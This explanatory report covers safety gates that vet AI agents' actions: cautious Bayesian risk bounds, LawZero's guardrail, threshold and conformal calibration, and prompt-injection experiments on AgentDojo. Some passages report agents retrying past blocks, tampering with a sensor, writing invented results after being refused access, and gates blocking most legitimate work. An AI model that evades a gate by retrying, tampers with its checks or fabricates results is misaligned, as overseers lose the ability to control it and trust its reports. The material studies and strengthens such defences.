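| Single cautious theory | Few | Low |
| Set of theories, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low |
| Set of theories, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
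| Set of theories, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions reduced it at a threshold of 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.1, explosions happened even when the risk was known exactly. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 choices would set off an explosion in 93 per cent of episodes.

The researchers also checked the estimates directly, using an agent that picked arms at random with no gate. With a large α, the estimates were too high in most cases, but those cases came from less dangerous arms. For arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, the estimates were usually too low.

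This is because the set is defined so that the gate keeps 1/α theories when all have equal weight. At the start of an episode, a gate with an α of 0.1 therefore keeps only ten of the 1,024 theories. A 95 per cent guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005, and at such low values the gate refused almost everything.

At intermediate values of α, the cautious gate was sometimes better than averaging and sometimes worse. The set-up favoured averaging, because the researchers drew each hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities that the agent considered equally likely. The agent's weights were therefore correct, and about 5 per cent of the arms to which it gave a 5 per cent chance of exploding would explode. Engineers can't count on having correct weights in a real plant. The experiment shows how α trades explosions against reward, but gives no evidence that the cautious methods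 achieve a better trade-off than averaging does.

### What the bounds require

Both guarantees fail if the true theory has no prior weight, for example if every theory assumes the vent valve works but it has stuck shut. Bengio and colleagues say that if the data are independent, the weight still moves to whichever theories come closest to the truth. But the closest theory can still be wrong about harm, and the weights may never settle. Their example is a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, such as one that predicts 60 per cent heads and one that predicts 40 per cent. As the tosses continue, each theory will at times have nearly all the weight and at times almost none.

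The obvious remedy is to consider far more theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any theory that can be written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, and gives shorter ones more prior weight. But the weights must add up to 1, so adding theories leaves less for each. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α below 0.00000005, and the gate has to take account of very implausible theories.

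This makes the gate more likely to block nearly everything. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In the reactor, one surviving theory might predict disaster from too little cooling and another from too much, as in the 1996 dye-factory explosion, and the gate would then have no action to allow. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, giving the gate evidence against needlessly pessimistic theories. They list limiting overcaution as an open problem.

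The bandit had few enough theories for a computer to update every weight exactly, but this is infeasible when each theory describes a whole plant or office. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the weights, so that most of the slow computation happens before the gate goes into service. Finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the weights, and the search has to run for each action the agent proposes. A learned estimator also makes errors, and the agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Calibration on labelled past cases avoids the search because it needs no world model.

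Someone also has to define harm. The method only requires harm to be a yes-or-no event. If a rule is ambiguous, the theories can include different readings of it, so an action that is harmful under a plausible reading has that counted against it. The method also needs data that carry information about harm, and the 2024 paper leaves collecting them to future work. Its 2026 successor describes choosing the harmful event as a very difficult normative question and doesn't try to settle it.

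The records may also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when the reactor really overheats and another predicts when the thermometer records overheating. While the thermometer works, both make the same predictions, so its readings can't distinguish them. If an agent tampered with the thermometer, the data would start to favour the theory about recordings. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until then. If the theory about real overheating also includes tampering as a harm, the gate can block the first attempt, whereas averaging could give that theory too little weight to affect the decision.

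### Guaranteed safe AI

The bounds are one way to implement part of guaranteed safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and others published in 2024. Bengio and colleagues summarise such a system as having a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks actions or whole policies against the specification. For the reactor, the world model is the set of coil theories with their weights, the specification is the 180 °C limit, and the verifier compares the risk estimate with the threshold. The proposal calls for quantitative guarantees before deployment, which may be probabilistic. It is an open question whether anyone can meet that standard for very capable AI.

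Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its output. The plan included funding for specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools and for trials in physical systems.

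The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme later cancelled its planned second round of projects in physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, though first-round projects continued. In one of these, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

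Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the aim is to verify software such as firewalls. Simplex-style controllers for physical systems remain a possible later application.

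### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio has continued the work on gates at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million from philanthropic backers. Canada and Germany have since contributed C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The group is developing "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

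LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the answer is to cause a harm its designers have listed, and how likely the same harm is if it gives no answer. If releasing the answer has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, the system withholds it.

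The 2026 paper makes this comparison in log-odds:

```
log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
withhold if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α
```

This α is an action threshold and is separate from the α that selects theories. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the risk rises from one to two in a million or from one to two in a hundred. The rule therefore sets no ceiling on the risk itself, and neither does Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold.

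The new guardrail also averages over theories instead of using the most cautious one. Its designers can lower the threshold to allow for errors, but a theory that predicts danger can still have too little weight to noticeably affect the average, as happened with the scale theory at 0.0209. The bounds from 2024 don't apply to this guardrail.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that the predictor itself might hide risks to pursue goals it has developed. LawZero addresses this with a training process that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio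 and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training does nothing to encourage. But neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet provide a numerical bound for any real system.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. According to the paper, a gate on actions would need a fallback instead.

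Much of the system had not been built by mid-2026. The safety case sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims in the training data but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also leaves open how to divide a limit on total risk among many releases. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) reported that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components.

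## Setting the threshold and calibrating it

The gate reaches a verdict by comparing the estimated risk with an action threshold. The reactor examples used thresholds of 0.05 and 0.06 without a reason for either number. Engineers can derive a threshold from how serious each kind of error is, or they can choose a tolerable error rate and use labelled past cases to find the threshold that achieves it.

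### Weighing a needless block against an accident

Suppose a needless block costs c_block, and a harmful action that gets through costs c_harm. If the action is harmful with probability p, blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_block on average, because the block is needless only if the action was acceptable. Allowing it costs p × c_harm on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

```
p × c_harm > (1 − p) × c_block

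which is the same as

p > c_block / (c_block + c_harm)
```

In the reactor, needless full cooling might spoil a batch worth £10,000, and a burst vessel might cost £9.99 million. The costs are in the ratio 1 to 999, so the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.001. Ray derives a more general rule that reduces to this one when a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next.

Chow's rule from 1970 differs only in that it penalizes every refusal, including the correct ones. That suits escalation, because reviewing an action takes the same amount of an operator's time whether or not the action turns out to be harmful. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, a gate should allow an action when its probability of harm, p, is below c, block it when p is above 1 −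 c, and ask a person in between.

The range of probabilities in which an agent should ask a human shifts when wrongly allowing an action and wrongly blocking one have different costs. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the limits of that range. Suppose an agent pays invoices. A fraudulent payment costs 999, a wrongly blocked invoice costs 1, and a clerk's check costs 0.1. If the clerk never makes a mistake, the gate should allow payments with a fraud probability below 0.0001, block those above 0.9 and send the rest to the clerk.

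People make mistakes, however. In its guidance, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that the operator of a well-designed process plant fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. If the clerk approved one fraudulent payment in ten, a check would cost 0.1 + 99.9p on average. The gate should then block every payment with p above about 0.009, which removes most of the range in which asking the clerk seemed worthwhile.

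### When nobody agrees on the costs

The £9.99 million includes only equipment, but an explosion can also kill people. If the company values the harm at £100 million, the threshold falls to about 0.0001, and at £1 billion it falls to 0.00001. Measuring the reactor can't settle which figure is right. The formula also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million as equivalent to losing £10,000 for certain. That makes little sense for a company that would go bankrupt after one explosion, or for neighbours who bear the risk and gain nothing from faster batches.

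*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to Chow's rule because costs are usually unknown in practice. Its other objection, that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has, is too strong. It is enough to know which side of the threshold p is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. If the threshold is 0.8, a p of 0.88 and a p of 0.96 lead to the same decision. But with a threshold of 0.001, the gate has to distinguish a risk of 0.0005 from one of 0.002. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee allowed errors of 0.1, which is 100 times that threshold.

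The usual alternative goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1933. Engineers fix the highest miss rate they will tolerate, then look for the rule with the fewest false blocks. Suppose a judge gives each proposal one of three scores:

| Judge's score | Share of harmful actions | Share of acceptable actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 70 |
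| Medium | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

The ratio measures how much more common a score is among harmful actions than among acceptable ones. The best rule blocks the scores with the highest ratios first, because blocking them catches the most harm for each false block. A gate that blocks only high scores has a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false-block rate of 1 per cent. If it also blocks medium scores, both rates are 10 per cent. To get a miss rate of 20 per cent, it would block every high score and a random half of the medium ones, which gives a false-block rate of 5.5 per cent.

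Ray applies a classical result on decision rules to gates and concludes that a gate can't improve on the best trade-off by recombining or repackaging the information already in its scores. It needs better information, for example from a judge that also sees the agent's earlier actions.

A fixed miss rate also stays the same when harmful actions become rarer or more common. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which one class of cases matters more than the other. When the less important class was twice as common, the rule with the fewest total errors misclassified 26 per cent of the important cases, while the Neyman–Pearson rule kept that figure at 5 per cent.

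But the method still requires a judgement about costs. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 proposals are harmful. A proposal with a medium score then has a 0.0022 probability of being harmful, so blocking all medium-scoring proposals saves money only if an accident costs at least 450 times as much as a needless block. Engineers who set a 10 per cent limit on misses have accepted that ratio, even if they never calculated it.

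### When harmful actions are rare

Take a gate with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 1 per cent. In a week with 10,000 proposals, its refusals depend heavily on how many of the proposals are harmful:

| Harmful proposals | Caught | Missed | Acceptable proposals blocked | Share of refusals that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |
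| 1 | 0.9 on average | 0.1 on average | about 100 | 0.9% |

The gate blocks nine of the ten harmful proposals and about 100 acceptable ones, so an operator who investigated every refusal would find a real danger in only about one in twelve. Training the agent better lowers that share, because the agent makes fewer harmful proposals while the gate still blocks acceptable ones.

The gate is still worth using. If a needless block counts as a loss of 1 and an accident as a loss of 999, ten harmful proposals a week would add up to a loss of 9,990 without the gate. With it, one miss and 100 needless blocks add up to 1,099. The gate reduces the total loss as long as an accident is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless block.

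### What safety standards tolerate

Engineers who build conventional protection systems have long worked to fixed failure rates. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and each level allows a tenth of the failures that the one below it allows. Its limits take two forms. One applies to equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the other to equipment that acts often or all the time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry group, uses the first form:

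| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

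A gate's miss rate resembles its chance of failing when needed, and on that measure a gate that misses 10 per cent of harmful actions falls just short of SIL 1. However, HSE uses that measure only for systems that have to act no more than once a year. The reactor's gate receives ten harmful proposals a week, so the limits on failures per hour apply. At a 10 per cent miss rate, it misses one a week, or about 0.006 an hour, which is some 600 times the SIL 1 limit. To reach SIL 1, the gate could miss only about one harmful proposal in 6,000.

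Much of the problem is how often the agent makes harmful proposals. It makes one every 17 hours, while under HSE's guidance the best rate that can be claimed for an ordinary control system is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The requirement on the gate would be less strict if the agent made fewer harmful proposals, or if there were separate protection such as a relief valve.

In aviation, the allowed failure rate depends on the severity of the outcome. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, allows failures that significantly reduce safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, those that could kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million, and those that could destroy the aircraft about once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculation is generally not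 enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable. Designers also have to justify their assumptions and data. A gate that relied on one judge to prevent a catastrophe would be hard to justify under the single-failure rule, however low the judge's measured miss rate.

These rates cover the whole protective chain. The 61508 Association calculates how often a system with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves would fail. The system fails once in 777 demands if its annual tests reveal every hidden fault. If the tests miss some faults, and the calculation allows more for faults that hit several parts together, it fails once in 295. The valves account for about 80 per cent of that risk. In the reactor too, a correct decision provides protection only if the valve carries it out.

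Learned models fit these standards poorly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers assess hardware by its measured random failures but software by how rigorously it was developed. Neither method suits a learned judge, because its mistakes don't come from random wear and nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) deals with this by giving the model its own entry, separate from random hardware faults, in the failure analysis of a braking system that has to recognise a sign. The entry covers both missed signs and false detections.

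The typical accuracy of AI models falls far short of strict safety requirements. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, contrasts the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for with SIL 4, which it equates to one failure in 100,000 years. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of leading image classifiers at about 1 per cent on a standard test. At that rate, a classifier processing 30 camera images a second would make over 1,000 errors an hour, though a system that compares successive images could discard many of these errors.

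Engineers therefore have to translate a tolerable accident rate into an error rate for the model. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance document for road vehicles, assumes they have already done this. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), they have not done it for cars that drive themselves and can hand control back to the driver.

### Dividing a risk budget over an episode

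A risk budget δ is the largest acceptable probability that something goes wrong during an episode. If the episode has H steps, the simplest approach is to give each step δ/H. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step, so the total stays within δ even if the steps influence one another. For example, a budget of 1 per cent over 20 steps allows 0.05 per cent per step.

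Used as a limit on the miss rate, δ/H is very strict, because it allows for an agent that proposes something harmful at every step. Suppose instead that a share q of proposals is harmful, the gate misses a share β of those, and the steps are independent. Ray gives the probability of an unsafe episode as

```
1 − (1 − q × β)^H
```

If a batch has 360 proposals, each with a 0.001 probability of being harmful (q), and the gate misses harmful proposals at a rate of 0.1 (β), 3.5 per cent of batches would include a missed harmful proposal. Keeping that to 1 per cent requires a miss rate of at most 2.8 per cent. The δ/H rule would require 0.0028 per cent, a thousandth of that rate.

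Nearly all of this difference comes from knowing q. Independence hardly matters here, since adding up the risks (360 × 0.001 × 0.1) gives 3.6 per cent. But q depends on the agent, and it can rise when developers retrain the agent or when the agent responds to a block by trying something else. A gate with a budget based on last year's q may then exceed that budget even if its miss rate stays the same.

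### Conformal risk control

A threshold that gives a 10 per cent miss rate on past cases may do worse on new ones, particularly if there were few past cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, corrects for this without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other measures of error, including miss rates. For a gate, the method works as follows:

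1. Engineers collect harmful actions of the kind the gate will face, and people confirm the labels. Suppose there are 19.
2. The judge scores each action. The three lowest scores might be 0.31, 0.44 and 0.52.
3. For each possible threshold, the engineers count the misses, meaning the harmful actions that score below it.
4. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies the condition below.
5. They fix that threshold, and the gate blocks every proposal that scores at or above it.

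```
(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate
```

Here n is the number of labelled harmful actions, and the added 1 counts the next harmful action as a miss. If the target is 10 per cent, one miss is acceptable because 2/20 is exactly 10 per cent, but two misses would give 15 per cent. The threshold is therefore 0.44, which misses only the action that scored 0.31.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new harmful action and the 19 old ones would not change their joint distribution. The new action is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The gate misses it only if its score is the lowest or second-lowest, which has a 2 in 20 chance of happening. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it fails if conditions change after calibration. It also has to hold for the harmful actions in particular. Scores from attempted thefts are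 little help in estimating how often the gate will miss a careless deletion.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images so that it would miss at most 10 per cent of each polyp's area on average, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The model missed an average of 9.87 per cent, so the threshold was only slightly stricter than necessary. In single trials, the figure typically varied by about one percentage point.

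That variation matters for a gate because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and they draw only one. With 19 labelled actions and a 10 per cent target, the resulting threshold has a 42 per cent chance of a true miss rate above 10 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance of one above 20 per cent. The target is also an average over kinds of harm, so a gate could meet it while missing every harmful action of one rare type.

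The error must also never increase as the gate becomes stricter. Misses meet this condition, since a lower threshold can only catch more harmful actions. Total harm may increase, however, because a gate that refuses more often could cause more explosions in a reactor where overcooling is dangerous. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. They propose assigning each threshold the worst error found at that threshold or any stricter one, which is safe but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee needs only a stable procedure, roughly one where an additional case has little effect on the chosen threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem for methods that adjust how an agent chooses its actions.

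### How many labelled cases it takes

Even with no misses, the left side of the condition can't fall below 1/(n + 1). A budget of 1 per cent over 20 steps sets a target of 0.0005, so n, the number of labelled harmful actions, must be at least 1,999. With fewer, no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block everything. With exactly 1,999, the threshold equals the lowest score among them, so a single harmful action that the judge scores low can make the gate block a large share of acceptable actions.

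An agent that makes ten harmful proposals a week would take nearly four years to produce that many. Meeting the same budget over a reactor batch of 360 steps requires 35,999 harmful examples. Engineers can write such examples themselves or provoke them in a simulator, but must then argue that they are exchangeable with the harmful proposals the agent will make in deployment.

The guarantee holds when its assumptions are true. In a simulation with 20 steps per episode, Ray calibrated an artificial judge to budgets between 1 and 20 per cent. At the smallest budget, 0.98 per cent of episodes were unsafe, and at the largest, 18.2 per cent were.

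Ray also describes calibrating on whole episodes, which avoids dividing by H. An episode counts as a failure if any harmful action in it scores below the threshold. A 1 per cent budget then needs only 99 recorded episodes, however many steps each has. But whole future episodes must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and this assumption is harder to defend when the gate's blocks change how an episode continues.

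Engineers who want confidence in the particular threshold they install, and not just in the average, need more data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a procedure that picks a threshold from the sorted scores so that the true miss rate exceeds the target with no more than a chosen probability. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the smallest sample for which this is possible. For 95 per cent confidence it is

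```
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − target miss rate)
```

For a 10 per cent target, this means 29 labelled harmful actions, compared with nine for conformal risk control. For a 0.05 per cent target, it means 5,990.

The same arithmetic gives the rule of three, a shortcut for interpreting a test with no failures. If a gate catches all n harmful actions in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A gate that catches 300 out of 300 may therefore still miss up to about 1 per cent, because a gate with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative, so 300 variants of one attack don't count as 300 tests.

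For the strictest aviation limit, the rule would require three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers can't test a finished system for that long, so they calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They can't do this for a judge because it has no such parts to measure separately.

### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

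Ray tested calibration on 23 judges, which ranged from small open models to commercial ones and included a purpose-built safety classifier. Each scored the same 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker had planted.

A common measure of a judge is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 23 judges had AUCs from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

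Ray repeatedly divided the items in half, calibrated each judge on one half and tested it on the other. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to do so, because a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 labelled harmful items and each half had only 17 or 18 of the 35.

With a target miss rate of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1 per cent of the harmful items and blocked 78 per cent of the acceptable ones (uncertainty range 66 to 90 per cent). The miss rate was probably so far below the target because the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie, and the gate blocks every item that ties with the threshold. With a 20 per cent target, Gemma missed 13.8 per cent of the harmful items, but there were so few items that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4 per cent.

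Calibration costs much less when the judge separates the two groups well. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, Ray calibrated four sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to a 10 per cent target:

| AUC | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

The gate had an AUC of 0.92 but still blocked more than half of the acceptable actions. The threshold depends on the few harmful actions with the lowest scores, while AUC averages over all the harmful actions. On AgentDojo, three judges with AUCs near 0.81 had visibly different false-block rates at the same miss rate. Ray therefore recommends stating the requirement directly, for example a miss rate of at most 5 per cent with a false-block rate of at most 10 per cent.

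The AgentDojo figures may understate how well judges can perform in deployment. The judges saw only the text of each instruction, without the agent's earlier steps or the source of the request, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own. A panel of models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. Ray notes that this could mean the labels measure something other than visible risk, or that the models share blind spots. Even a well-calibrated threshold gives assurance only about violations like those in the calibration set, so calibrating on ordinary violations gives none about disguised ones.

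## How blocking changes what the agent does next

Unlike in the static tests of judges, where no verdict affected the next item, a working agent receives the gate's verdict and can change its next action in response. If the gate refuses a payment, the agent may give up, ask the user, or split the payment into smaller ones. Error rates measured on actions recorded without a gate can't show which of these will happen.

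### Two agents with the same record

Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each make two proposals. The first proposal is harmful with probability q. If the gate allows it, both agents follow it with an acceptable one, so recordings made without a gate look the same for both. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its error rates are also the same for both. The agents differ only after a block, when one proposes nothing harmful and the other makes a new proposal that is harmful with probability p.

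Suppose q is 0.1 and p is 0.5. Without a gate, either agent causes harm in 10 per cent of episodes. A gate that blocks the first proposal and allows the second makes one agent safe, but the other now causes harm in 50 per cent of episodes. To make that agent safe, the gate has to block both proposals, which raises the average number of needless blocks per episode from 0.9 to 1.4. No method can identify the agent from only the judge's scores and recordings of ungated runs.

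### Counting what follows a block

The cost rule for setting a threshold weighed the harm a block avoids against the value a needless block loses. Ray's more general rule adds the change in what happens afterwards:

```
block if  λ × p − w × (1 − p) ≥ Γ

Γ = expected later cost after blocking − expected later cost after allowing
```

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, λ is the cost of harm, and w is the cost of a needless block. Later costs include harm and further needless blocks. If blocking doesn't change what follows, Γ is zero and the threshold is w/(λ + w), as before.

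With λ at 999 and w at 1, that threshold is 0.001. If a block tends to push the agent towards worse alternatives and adds 2 to later losses, the gate should block only above 0.003. If a block usually makes the agent abandon a risky plan and reduces later losses by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.0005.

Engineers can use this rule only if they know how the agent responds to a block. Ray works through an invented case where the response is known. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40 per cent of the time and a low score otherwise. It is harmful with probability 0.8 if it scores high and 0.2 if it scores low. If the gate allows the proposal, the episode ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes one more proposal, which always gets a low score. This second proposal is harmful with probability 0.6 if the first scored high and 0.02 if the first scored low.

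Ray calculated the fewest needless blocks with which each kind of gate could keep harmful episodes to 5 per cent:

| What the gate takes into account | Needless blocks per episode |
|---|---|
| Everything so far, including the first score | 0.551 |
| The current score and whether this is a retry | 0.863 |
| The current score only, with a fixed threshold | 1.137 |

A fixed threshold that blocks only high scores lets every retry through, and 36 per cent of episodes end in harm. To cut that to 5 per cent, the gate has to block everything in about 86 per cent of episodes, chosen at random. A gate that stores the first score can block retries that follow a high score and allow those that follow a low one, which halves the needless blocks.

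### Running the agent again with the gate in place

Developers have to observe how a real agent responds to blocking. Ray ran an agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes in which an attacker had planted instructions in the tools' outputs, then repeated the episodes with each of two gates. The stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked calls that scored 0.5 or more. The lighter one used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7.

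| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's work. In the 560 episodes of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85 per cent of calls and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lighter gate's overall improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The improvement was clear only in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where successful attacks fell from 25 to 11.

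Gemma-2-9B, which Ray used as the reference judge in the static tests, did little to stop attacks in the banking tasks. At its strictest setting it blocked 35 per cent of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task completion fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes succeeded, and compared each episode's outcome with and without a gate. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Replaying old recordings through the lighter gate could not have revealed those 22 attacks, because they weren't in the recordings.

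Ray attributes the new attacks to blocks that diverted the agent onto another path. Some may be due to chance, since the agent's behaviour varied between runs. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first run of the 389 episodes and 38 in the second. In the first run, the lighter gate blocked no calls in the travel tasks, yet successful attacks there rose from eight to nine. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many outcomes change without a gate.

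*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that also let the agent replan after each refusal. Planted instructions led a small Llama model into a prohibited state in six of 12 episodes without a gate and in none of 12 with one. With so few episodes, the true rate with the gate could still be as high as 24 per cent.

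### How agents respond to a refusal

Agents often retry an action after it is blocked. *LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When refusals gave no reason, one model made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions. When the gate named the broken rule and added a hint, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times instead of 34, though this was still only 9 per cent of the actions the gate had refused.

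Where the error message appears in the conversation also affects what the agent does next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied failed tool calls, including denials of permission, rather than safety gates. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 per cent of cases if the error stayed in the tool's output. It stopped in only 2 per cent of cases when the researchers deleted the failed call and added a note about it to the user's earlier message. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, it stopped every time.

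They also gave a coding agent tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With one model, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a file of invented results in 33 per cent of runs; with another, it averaged 3.8 requests and invented results in 50 per cent. When the note was in a new message, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. There were only six tasks per model, but the invented files suggest that a blocked agent may cause a different harm that the gate's specification doesn't cover.

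Responses also vary between models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refuses when it has no relevant answer. With this tool, three agents declined to answer 83.7 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 24.4 per cent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. Yet in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code obeyed a server's notice denying access even when it had been told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check. Developers who change the model or the tools therefore need to rerun the tests, even if the gate stays the same.

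For physical control, engineers can include the gate, or safety filter, in the agent's training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way converges to the best safe behaviour, provided the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. Robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learned strategies that avoided unnecessary overrides. But *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can grow dependent on the filter and perform badly without it.

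### Why repeated attempts get past a gate

Retries can defeat a gate even if the agent isn't trying to evade it. Suppose an agent needs to free space on a full disk, and every command it might use has a 4 per cent risk of destroying something important. The gate blocks any command whose risk it estimates at above 3 per cent. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

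A command passes if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of n commands passes is

```
1 − (1 − 0.1587)^n
```

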